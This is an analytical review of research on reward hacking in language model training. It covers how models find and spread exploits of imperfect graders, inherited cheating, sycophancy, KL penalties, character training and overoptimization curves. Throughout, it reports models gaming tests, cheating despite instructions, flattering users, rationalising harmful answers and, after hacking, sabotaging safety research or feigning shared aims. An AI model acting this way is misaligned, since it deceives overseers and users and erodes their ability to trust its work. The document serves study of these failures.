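For a five-digit answer, raising *a*, the chance of getting each digit right, from 60% to 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 8% to 33% to 77%. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on arithmetic seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as most likely.

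The same effect could make gaming look abrupt. Suppose a banking system needs locks in 20 places, and the model's chance of including each one falls from 99% to 95% to 90%. The chance that the whole system is secure falls from 82% to 36% to 12%. The harm to the bank is real, since a thief needs only one missing lock. But the model's chance of including each lock has fallen by only nine percentage points, and anyone counting individual locks could have noticed the decline early. Similarly, Deng and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which half the outputs are hacks. A slow rise can also reach that level, so an onset date doesn't show that the rise was sudden.

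Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that real jumps are impossible, and later studies found some that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the right answer on two exam benchmarks rose only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks with discontinuous results, including modular arithmetic and some translation.

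Chance can also create or hide a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into two clusters on an addition task, even under a continuous measure. A jump between two model sizes may therefore be luck if researchers train only one model of each size. Averaging over many models of each size may produce a smooth curve even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some abrupt changes. It is still unclear which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

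### When the change would be gradual

A general insight about raters leads to a jump only if it is accurate enough to act on. The bank's model might learn that reviewers test with one user at a time, but find that they miss only 80% of the flaws that such tests should fail to reveal. Reviewers would have to miss six in seven, or about 86%, for the model to gain from leaving out a lock. The model would still have to learn which kinds of program are safe to exploit, and the total would rise as it learned them.

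If tasks differ enough, competition between strategies makes overall gaming rise smoothly. Suppose the starting share of gaming ranges from one in ten on some tasks to one in a billion on others. Gaming reaches 50% when *D*/β is about 2 on the first tasks and about 21 on the last. If the tasks are spread evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, overall gaming rises almost steadily as *D*/β increases, although each task has its own S-shaped switch. Overall gaming also stays low if the reward for honest work rises as fast as the reward for gaming.

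Growing ability leads to gradual change when a partly developed exploit already earns reward. Pan and colleagues' glucose agent was rewarded for lowering a patient's health risk, regardless of what treatment cost. Agents with larger networks gave more insulin, and treatment costs rose without a phase transition. Insulin doses can increase by small amounts, unlike a car's choice of whether to merge from a ramp.

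Hidden changes become visible gradually if developers check the situations where they occur. The bank could send a random 5% of its unreviewed programs to a specialist in timing flaws. If the model wrote 1,000 such programs a week and omitted a lock from 10% of them, the specialist would see about five flawed programs each week, long before the share with a missing lock reached 90%. This works only if the model can't tell which programs the specialist will see.

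## Whether training can find the rater's blind spots

An incentive to exploit a blind spot has no effect until the model happens to exploit it. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the model wrote and the grader scored highly, but it provides no signal about outputs the model never wrote. The exact solution to the training objective does not account for this limit. When *D*/β is 18, that solution raises a gaming strategy's share from one in a million to 98%, but a real training run might end before the model has tried the strategy once.

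If each attempt produces an exploit with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose an exploit depends on three unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, so that *p* is one in a million. The model then has about a 10% chance of finding it in 100,000 attempts, and 63% in a million. If predicting the rater well makes each choice ten times as likely, *p* rises to one in a thousand, and 10,000 attempts are almost always enough. Only attempts at tasks where the exploit works count towards *N*. If it works on 1% of the bank's programs, a million programs give the model only 10,000 chances.

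A better model of the rater can therefore make gaming easier to find as well as more rewarding. This could produce a fairly sudden change across generations of models. Suppose each generation is ten times as likely as the last to try a particular exploit, starting from one in ten million per attempt, and each makes 100,000 attempts in training. The chance of finding it is then about 1% for the first generation, 10% for the second, 63% for the third and almost 100% for the fourth.

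But a model may know what reviewers overlook without using that knowledge when it writes code. Beigi and colleagues found that models that could already explain how to exploit their tests soon began cheating more. This suggests that such knowledge raises *p*, but it doesn't show by how much.

### From a first success to a takeover

A single success usually isn't enough, because one rewarded output changes the model only slightly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, measured how many successes it takes. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with AI judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers. For each type of worthless answer, they calculated what they call its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

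$$\text{exposure} = n \, p \, a$$

Here *n* is the number of outputs per step (256), *p* is how often the model gives that type of answer, and *a* is how often the judge accepts it. If the model gives the answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, the exposure is about 2.6 rewards per step.

Without intervention, the model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, so their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised *p* by mixing worthless answers into an earlier stage of training. They counted an exploit as taking off if its share of test answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next test.

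This happened in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted answers, and the first exploit to take off was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which exploit would take off first in six of the 12 runs, and the model's own habits did so in only two. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs, and none took off in the runs without planted answers.

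The exploits that became common had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. The discovery formula gives the chance of only one success, so it understates the difficulty. At a fixed rate of one in a million, 234 successes would take about 234 million attempts. The actual number would be lower because each reward makes the next success slightly more likely.

Training also reinforces an accepted answer more strongly on hard problems, because the algorithm compares each output with others for the same prompt. With eight outputs per prompt, an accepted answer is reinforced seven times as strongly when it is the only one accepted as when seven are. Takeoffs occurred only on problems that the model had initially solved once or twice in eight tries, although the judges accepted worthless answers equally often on the easier problems.

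Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. They conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the verifier makes it. In one of these studies, incomplete test suites accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training score. But these false passes did not become more common over 800 steps, and performance on separate tests did not suffer.

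Lyu and colleagues studied one small model with exploits they had planted, so their threshold of 1.92 is unlikely to apply elsewhere. The order in which exploits start increasing rapidly within a run is easier to predict than the timing, which varied in Deng and colleagues' experiments even between runs with identical settings.

### Gradual warning or a sudden takeover

Because the model has to find exploits, failure could be either gradual or sudden. Suppose the bank's model hits on one exploit once in every 100 programs, a second once in every 10,000 and a third once in every million. It will probably find them in that order. The bank will see the first exploit early, while it is still dealing with fairly simple mistakes, and can improve its reviews before the model finds the others.

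If the only exploit is the one-in-a-million kind, the model's work may look honest for most of the run. Once the exploit has been rewarded enough times, it takes over along the S-shaped curve, and the bank has no earlier cases to learn from.

The outcome depends mainly on how the exposures are spread out. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an exploit with twice the exposure took off in roughly half the time. Exposures ranging from high to low would therefore produce a series of separate failures, while a large gap between exposures would produce a long quiet period. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models discovered different judge biases at very different times, which resembles the series of separate failures.

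When exploits are rare, chance also affects whether training finds them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed because the model found a weakness in its judge. If each run has a 50% chance of collapse, a developer who does two runs has a 25% chance of seeing neither collapse and concluding that the judge is safe.

Fixing exploits can turn a gradual failure into a sudden one. Developers fix the exploits they see, which are mostly easy to find, and the rare ones remain. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had taken off first and repeated the training. Another exploit took off only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had, because they had planted many exploits with similar exposures. With naturally occurring exploits, the delay could be much longer, and developers might think the fix had worked.

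The first exploit that developers see may not be the one the judge accepts most often, either. In three of four runs with two planted exploits, the second overtook the first by the end of training, even though its initial exposure had been below 1.92. Once the first exploit appeared in most outputs, it no longer scored above average, but the second still did because the judge accepted it more often.

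Developers can influence when hacking becomes dominant without repairing the grader. Deng and colleagues found that it happened sooner with more attempts per problem, which is consistent with the discovery formula. Starting with easy problems had the same effect, possibly because it grouped the hard problems, where honest successes are rare, at the end. The researchers also used their simulator to choose four problem orders that looked safer, and in real training these delayed hacking by an average of 97% compared with four more conventional orders.

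### Exploits inherited from earlier training

A model may already have an exploit when reinforcement learning begins. Li and colleagues contrast two explanations for hacking, that the model inherits it from earlier training and that reinforcement learning amplifies it. The exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective supports inheritance, because two outputs with the same score keep the same odds relative to each other. If 1% of a model's passing answers to a prompt are hacks before training, 1% still are afterwards. Real training can differ, since what a model learns on one task affects others.

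In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found both inheritance and amplification. They gave models arithmetic puzzles written as programming tasks. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by exploiting a weakness in the test setup, and a separate hidden check recorded whether it had solved the puzzle.

With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack. The researchers then gave the other six preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including some where o4-mini had cheated because it couldn't solve the puzzle. The cheating solutions made up 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

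All six models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began hacking within about 100 steps and eventually hacked on 80–90% of attempts. None of the other four reached that rate. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, although it was about the same size as the two that did, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. A few bad examples can therefore be enough for a model to learn to hack during reinforcement learning, but they don't affect every model the same way.

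When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that the examples had caused the hacking. They also seem to have influenced how the model hacked, since Qwen2.5-7B almost always attacked the tests, while a model that had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone used a different approach.

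The share of cheating examples mattered more than their number. In a further test, 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples showed cheating, and higher shares made hacking start earlier in all three small models tested. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every share. At 5%, it had seen only 100 cheating examples, fewer than in the larger dataset that had left it hacking less than 20% of the time.

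Learning to exploit one task also made exploits more likely on another. After training on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B was tested on a standard programming benchmark it had not trained on. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3% before any of this training to 38%. The model used a different exploit from the one it had used on the puzzles. Finding one blind spot can therefore raise *p* for others, which makes a rapid series of failures more likely than if the model had to find each one separately.

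### Models that had read about exploits

Some researchers tell the model about exploits in advance, so it doesn't have to find them itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models this information in documents or prompts, then trained them on programming tasks where the exploits worked. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that models that learned to hack then misbehaved in unrelated tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists examples, including sabotaging safety research and pretending to share the developers' aims.

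Jose and Stastny reproduced this pattern with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Misalignment rose as hacking began, but not in runs that never learned to hack. In one set of runs, misalignment levelled off once nearly every answer was a successful hack, probably because equal scores gave training nothing more to reinforce. When the prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to hack but stayed about as well behaved as models that never had. The rise in misalignment therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets hacking, as well as on the hacking itself.

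Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results. Their models learned to hack reliably in many settings, but the effect on other behaviour varied between models and tests. If the stronger results hold more generally, finding an exploit can also abruptly change a model's other behaviour. But those results don't show that the model had begun to predict its grader better, since the researchers had supplied the exploits.

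The institute's experiments are better evidence on whether knowing about an exploit is enough to make a model use it. Golechha and colleagues trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing exploits. The models learned the information, but most were no more likely to hack than before unless the researchers mildly encouraged them. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models began to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers instead described the exploits in the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most settings, despite an instruction not to. Describing exploits in the prompt evidently led to hacking more reliably than training the models on documents about them.

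Jose and Stastny found that training on documents had a stronger effect. Their model already had hints in its prompt, and training it on about 56,000 documents made it start hacking sooner and more reliably, usually within 10 to 15 steps. But the documents also described hacking as acceptable, so the effect could have come from the information about exploits, the message that hacking is acceptable, or both.

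### When one agent's discovery reaches others

The search is also easier if models can learn from each other's discoveries. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were told not to cheat and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

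When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could see what others had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights did not change, so the increase came entirely from seeing the accepted submission.

In larger networks, each agent saw the work of six others but was not told whether that work had passed. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated in each network of 256. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A group is also more likely than a single agent to discover an exploit in the first place. If each agent had a one in a thousand chance of finding one, there would be a 23% chance that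 at least one agent in a network of this size did.

Telling agents what the grader would accept had a large effect on cheating, even when they had no example to copy. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in a team and had neither this information nor any earlier work to look at. Agents may cheat more when they can predict what the grader will accept, though Vaid favours the explanation that they treat acceptance as permission. But agents also copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated, perhaps because the examples gave them a method.

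The spread of cheating had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

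An exploit that spreads this way could outlast the conversation if developers trained models on the agents' accepted work. The cheating examples that made up 1.2% of Khalifa and colleagues' dataset got there in much the same way, because the filter kept whatever passed the tests.

### How much pretraining removes the bottleneck

Pretraining data describes many exploits, and Jose and Stastny suggest that it may cover reward hacking unusually well. This doesn't guarantee that a model will try them. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models did not learn to hack without the cheating examples, and Lyu and colleagues' model rarely gave worthless answers on its own. Larger models might use what they learned in pretraining more often. Longer training also gives any model more chances to do so, and a hundred times as many attempts make up for a *p* that is a hundred times smaller.

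For many human errors, there may be little to discover. People often write flattering or overconfident text, so a model that has learned from their writing will produce some of it from the first training step, and training can reinforce it at once if raters prefer it. The bank's missing locks are similar. Human programmers forget locks too, so a model that imitates them will sometimes leave one out by accident, and the reviewers' scores can then reinforce the omission.

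Understanding the rater matters more for exploits that need several unusual choices and earn no reward until all of them are in place. A model would rarely make all of these choices by accident, but one that already knows how its readers think could work out the whole combination in a single attempt. It would also need to know about the particular grader, because it couldn't infer from general knowledge of people that the bank's reviewers test programs with only one user at a time.

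## The reply that language models already model their readers

The threshold argument depends on a model becoming able to predict its raters at some point and then changing its behaviour. One reply is that language models could make such predictions before anyone rated their answers. People write for particular readers, so predicting text requires accounting for both the writer and the reader. For example, how a letter to a child continues depends on what the child knows, and how a phishing email continues depends on what the victim will overlook. A network that predicts both well has learned something about what readers believe and what they fail to notice.

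Language models have become better at modelling their readers over several generations, and developers have trained each generation on feedback. Some of these models flattered their users, as GPT-4o did, but feedback training kept producing useful assistants. According to the reply, models already have this ability, so any harm should grow as gradually as the ability has. This is an objection only to the claim that feedback fails suddenly. Training may still favour satisfying the raters, and may have done so all along.

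Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defends the first step. He argues that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of the likely author of the text so far, and that these inferences shape what the model writes, much as a person's intentions shape their writing. He supports this with a survey of experiments on models he calls error-prone. The paper concerns authors more than readers, but an author usually aims to affect some reader.

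### Having, accuracy and use

The reply fails to distinguish three things that a model might acquire at different times. In the banking example, the model has a model of the rater if it has learned that reviewers prefer short, clear code. It may also predict which flaws the reviewers will miss, which requires accuracy about errors that the reviewers themselves don't know about. Finally, it may use its model of the rater to choose what to do, for example by leaving out a lock because it predicts that nobody will notice.

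The reply is strongest on the first of these. Accuracy on unknown errors is harder, because the model must both predict what the rater will believe and identify what is true. Human text reveals a lot about what people believe, but it contains the truth only where somebody has written it down. Wentworth has suggested two cases. In one, raters believe something that experts have already refuted, and a model trained on the experts' papers can learn the correct answer. In the other, the experts are wrong too, so the model has to work out the truth itself. How soon it can do that depends on its ability in the subject, not on how long it has been modelling readers.

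The history of feedback training is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the training would still appear to work if models exploited errors that neither raters nor developers noticed. Checks that don't depend on raters' approval, such as Ouyang and colleagues' count of made-up information, cover only the errors someone thought to look for.

Even a smooth rise in accuracy can cause an abrupt change in behaviour, as in the earlier calculation for the bank. So although language models learned to model their readers gradually, they could still start to exploit that ability suddenly.

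### What models infer about people

There is good evidence that chat models infer traits of their users. In one example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions going to the gym to lift heavy weights. The model is then asked to fill in a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and gives the gender as male. The researchers traced this guess to particular neurons.

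Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further and edited such a picture. They asked three chat models multiple-choice questions about the people in some 58,000 conversations and prompts, covering 13 traits such as education and trust in AI. They then learned to compress each model's internal state into 128 numbers from which a second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the conversation, could reproduce the answers. Changing these numbers changed what the model inferred about the person. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, targeted changes switched 78% of answers about a trait to a chosen value, while random changes of the same size switched 13%.

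The edits also changed how the models responded. Changing a user's apparent income from middle to low led to cheaper travel recommendations, and changing the user's apparent intent altered whether the model refused the same harmful request. These models therefore use their picture of the user to decide how to respond. The edits were imprecise, since answers about other traits changed 37% of the time. All three models had already been through post-training (everything developers do after pretraining), so the experiment doesn't establish when they acquired this picture or began to use it.

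Holmov and colleagues measured the models' beliefs about their users but not the accuracy of those beliefs. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested accuracy more directly, by having models predict whether a person would agree with a statement. Scores were around 50 on politics, religion and society when the models had no information about the person. They rose to 58.5 on politics, 65.7 on religion and 57.5 on society when the models had both demographic details and some of the person's other beliefs.

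These gains are modest, and newer models may do better. The task is also easier in one respect than exploiting a rater, because people can report what they believe, but reviewers can't list the flaws they miss. To measure how well a model predicts those misses, researchers would need cases where they know the truth and the raters are wrong, and would have to ask the model to predict the raters' verdict.

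### Yielding to users before and after feedback

If models were sycophantic before any feedback training, that would suggest that pretraining gives them a tendency to please as well as a model of the reader. Early results conflicted. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The following year, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

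Yao and colleagues think that the two sides were measuring different behaviours. They compared 13 versions of open models from five training histories, from base models to released ones. In one test, they put a claim about the answer before a multiple-choice question. Every base model gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", so the models had evidently learned during pretraining whose claims to trust. They made ten comparisons of this kind for each base model, its released versions and four sets of questions, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

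However, at least half of the effect of the professor's claim had nothing to do with trust, because merely mentioning an option made the models more likely to choose it. In base models, the professor's claim raised the odds of the named answer only about three times as much as a mention did. In the released versions of three of the model families, it raised them between about 7 and 55 times as much.

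In the other test, the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. If the user named a wrong alternative, most released models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. An objection without a reason is hardly evidence, so this looks more like compliance than learning from the user.

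Giving in to users therefore seemed to come from post-training, but not necessarily from feedback. The Tülu-3 models gave in most after the first stage, in which they imitated example conversations, and less after they were trained on people's preferences. The OLMo-2 models gave in more with each stage.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 versions of models from 30 training histories and usually found that the models yielded to users even before post-training. In one scenario, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, for example that this was wrong, and then had the user disagree. This may explain some of the difference from the results of Yao and colleagues, whose models defended correct answers they had given themselves.

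The timing in Huang and Cai's results doesn't fit uniformly smooth growth. The K2-Horizon models yielded to contrary opinions from the earliest version tested. OLMo-3 7B initially dropped its verdict 24 percentage points more often after a contrary opinion than after a neutral remark. Within 2,000 training steps, the gap rose to 59 points. The jump came when the developers added instructions and responses to the pretraining data, so the new data seems a likelier cause than a new ability to predict people.

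A general tendency to yield often comes from pretraining, but post-training mostly determines which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict those questions for released models from earlier versions, after allowing for how each version behaved without pressure. In models with a shared base, predicting from the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining error. Predicting from the version saved after the model's own preference training removed 85–98%, while predicting from a differently trained model with the same base removed at most 44%. These results give more support to the reply's claim about having a model of readers than to any claim that the use of that model was fixed from the start. Huang and Cai did not test whether models learn to yield where human raters are most likely to be wrong.

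### Simplicia and Doomimir

Zack Davis presents the dispute as a series of dialogues between the characters Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Doomimir dismisses a model's helpful persona as roleplay. Simplicia answers that "a simulation of an agent is an agent", and that a language model does useful work by generalizing from the reasoning steps a human would use.

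In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Doomimir compares the language model to an actress who plays a drunk. She has to know what drunk people would say, but being drunk herself would get in the way. Likewise, an AI that can predict nice people doesn't have to be nice. It could use those predictions to work out what makes raters press the thumbs-up button. Doomimir sees no reason for the AI's model of a nice person to take control of the AI, any more than an employee's beliefs about what the boss wants take control of the employee's brain.

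Simplicia objects that this comparison assumes an agent that existed before training. She says a language model isn't an agent that has a model, because "the model is the model". If training has produced a system that computes nice behaviour, nothing else needs to be behind that behaviour. Doomimir replies that this is true only for now, because powerful systems will search for ways to reach goals, and since raters make mistakes, training will push that search towards playing the training game. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but thinks it depends on how deep learning works in practice.

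In the comments, Davis and Wentworth, who wrote as Doomimir, discussed Christiano's distinction between systems that reason about people and systems that reason as people do. Simplicia puts current language models in the second group. GPT-4 suggested bribing raters to get high ratings, but it listed the idea seventh out of eight, and she sees a difference between explaining bribery and trying to maximize reward. GPT-4 had a model of raters but showed no sign of using it against them.

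Doomimir points to a robot hand trained on human feedback, which learned to hover between a ball and the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. Simplicia thinks this is a poor guide to language models, because the robot learned everything from reinforcement. A language model gets most of its abilities from human text, and the KL penalty lets feedback change it only slightly.

Doomimir answers that this makes things worse. He argues that the idea that a person might change an answer for $100 is simple for a system that has read the internet, so pretraining should make raters easier to exploit. He adds that people who work with RLHF report more exploitation as models grow, but this is hearsay. Another commenter objected that the claim means little without numbers, since the hopeful view can hold even if pretraining makes exploitation easier, as long as it doesn't make it overwhelmingly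 easier.

Simplicia then asks why GPT-4 doesn't threaten or bribe its raters, if it is clever enough to think of doing so. Wentworth answers that threats and empty promises don't work very well. As a Boy Scout, he did an exercise where each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist. As he remembers it, only two people succeeded. One paid a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. He expects models to find similarly subtle methods, such as detailed citations that no rater has time to check. This reasonably explains the absence of threats, but it also makes his view harder to test, because he expects the exploitation to be hard to see.

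A reader of a later dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*, complained that Doomimir never mentions situational awareness. The omission also matters for the continuity reply, because a model can't learn from old text that someone is scoring its current answer, or who that person is. This knowledge could be new even if the model could already model readers.

### What the KL penalty protects

Simplicia's appeal to the KL penalty can be checked against the training objective. Suppose a certain kind of answer has probability *q* under the reference model. A policy that gives only answers of that kind has a KL divergence of at least

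$$\ln\frac{1}{q}$$

In the drug trial example, the reference model wrote the misleading summary 10% of the time. A model that always writes it has a divergence of about 2.3 from the reference model. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.12 points, far less than the summary's one-point advantage. If the reference model would threaten the rater once in a billion answers, a model that always made threats would have a divergence of about 20.7 and a penalty of 1.04 points, slightly more than a one-point advantage.

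The penalty therefore discourages threats and bribes, as Simplicia expected, but does little about flattery and omissions, because it depends on how unusual an answer is, not whether it is honest. A later comment in Doomimir's voice similarly points out that staying close to web text isn't safe in itself, because the web contains plenty of reasoning about threats and promises. This is true but incomplete, since *q* is the probability of an answer to a particular prompt. A threat is unlikely in the summary of a drug trial, however many scams the web contains. Some recent training recipes leave the penalty out, so it offers no protection there.

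*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases despite the penalty when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the reference model's high-scoring outputs. For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, but in 60% of those that score well. Training then makes agreement more common. If only 10% of the high-scoring answers agreed, training would make agreement rarer. This could help explain why yielding rose in some of Huang and Cai's models and fell in others. The paper proposes a separate constraint that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model, but this would leave in place whatever sycophancy the model had learned from human text.

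### Whether a trained character resists

Simplicia is also hopeful because, if developers reward honest and helpful behaviour while the stakes are low, the model may keep behaving that way later, much as she avoids heroin because she doesn't want to become an addict. A model with a good character could then understand its raters without exploiting them.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether such a character survives training that rewards the opposite. They taught OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. In one version, the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, while in another they were derived from a broader value, support for America. The researchers trained the model first on invented documents about the rules, then on example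 answers that followed them, and finally by reinforcement learning with an AI judge.

The researchers then trained these models, and the original, on programming tasks where cheating earned reward. They measured cheating on separate problems whose tests contradicted the task, so no correct program could pass. They told the models to stop and report such tests. The original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model with assigned rules reached 52%, and the one with rules based on a value reached 13%.

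Results varied so much between repeated runs that Khursheed and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two models, and they had trained each character only once. Their results therefore don't show that giving reasons for the rules protected the second model. Neither character stopped the model from learning to cheat. Continuing to reward it for following the constitution, in about a quarter of the training, didn't reduce cheating on these problems either.

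The character did persist on tasks that were unlike the training. One set of mostly written tasks came with a stated standard that was easy to game, such as scoring a thank-you note by how often it used words like "grateful". The models with a trained character still gamed the standard about half as often as the original model did after the same training. So a character can limit how far cheating spreads, even if it doesn't stop a model from learning the cheating that training rewards.

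A second experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the models with a trained character. After 120 steps the rates were about the same. The models with a trained character still remembered their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply. One described a shiv as "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers.

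These experiments used programs or AI judges as graders, so they don't show how well a character lasts when the graders are humans with blind spots. They also tested only one fairly small model, and in the programming experiment the model could cheat on every training task. A character might last longer where cheating is rewarded only occasionally.

Khursheed and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to separating having a model of the rater from using it. They began some harmful requests with a message from a supposed human grader, who claimed to give low scores to hedging and partial answers. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers, with or without the message. The researchers then rewarded harmful answers only when the message was present. After 150 training steps, the model answered 96% of new requests harmfully with the message and fewer than 1% without it. It also responded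 to a paraphrase of the message that avoided the original wording.

The model's reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers gave the grader's preference as a reason to comply. The model could presumably understand the message from the start, but it began to act on it only when training rewarded that. This was a single run in which the researchers deliberately rewarded the behaviour, and the stated reason may not be the real cause. Still, the model's use of information about its grader changed almost completely, even though its ability to understand that information probably changed very little.

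## What overoptimization curves show about the shape of the failure

If training against an imperfect grader eventually makes a model's work worse, researchers can plot the decline and see whether it is gradual or sudden. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues plotted an early curve of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short Reddit post summaries, then trained several policies against it with different KL penalties. Raters compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people.

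Under a strong penalty, training improved the summaries. As the researchers loosened the penalty, the reward model predicted further gains, but people's preference for the summaries peaked and then fell. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements. This is called overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher score reflects better work.

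Stiennon and colleagues also found quirks in their later reward models that a policy could exploit. On posts where people tell embarrassing stories, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored a summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added at the end. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did so only a quarter of the time. But the larger model scored a post's title written twice higher than the title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

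These errors come from the reward model rather than from the people it imitates. The curve shows a policy drifting away from what raters like, while the threshold argument is about work that raters like but shouldn't. The curve is still useful evidence about how failure develops when a policy exploits its grader.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring such curves precisely takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model because they treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy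 and tracked the gold score.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, where the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the model's weights alone but changes which answers come out, and the resulting KL divergence from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

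With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here *a* reflects how much optimization helps at first and *b* how quickly the damage builds up. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory, and the second can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-*n* formula, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

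Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, this means

$$a - 2bd = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{with a gain of } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$a - b\ln d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad \text{with a gain of } b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

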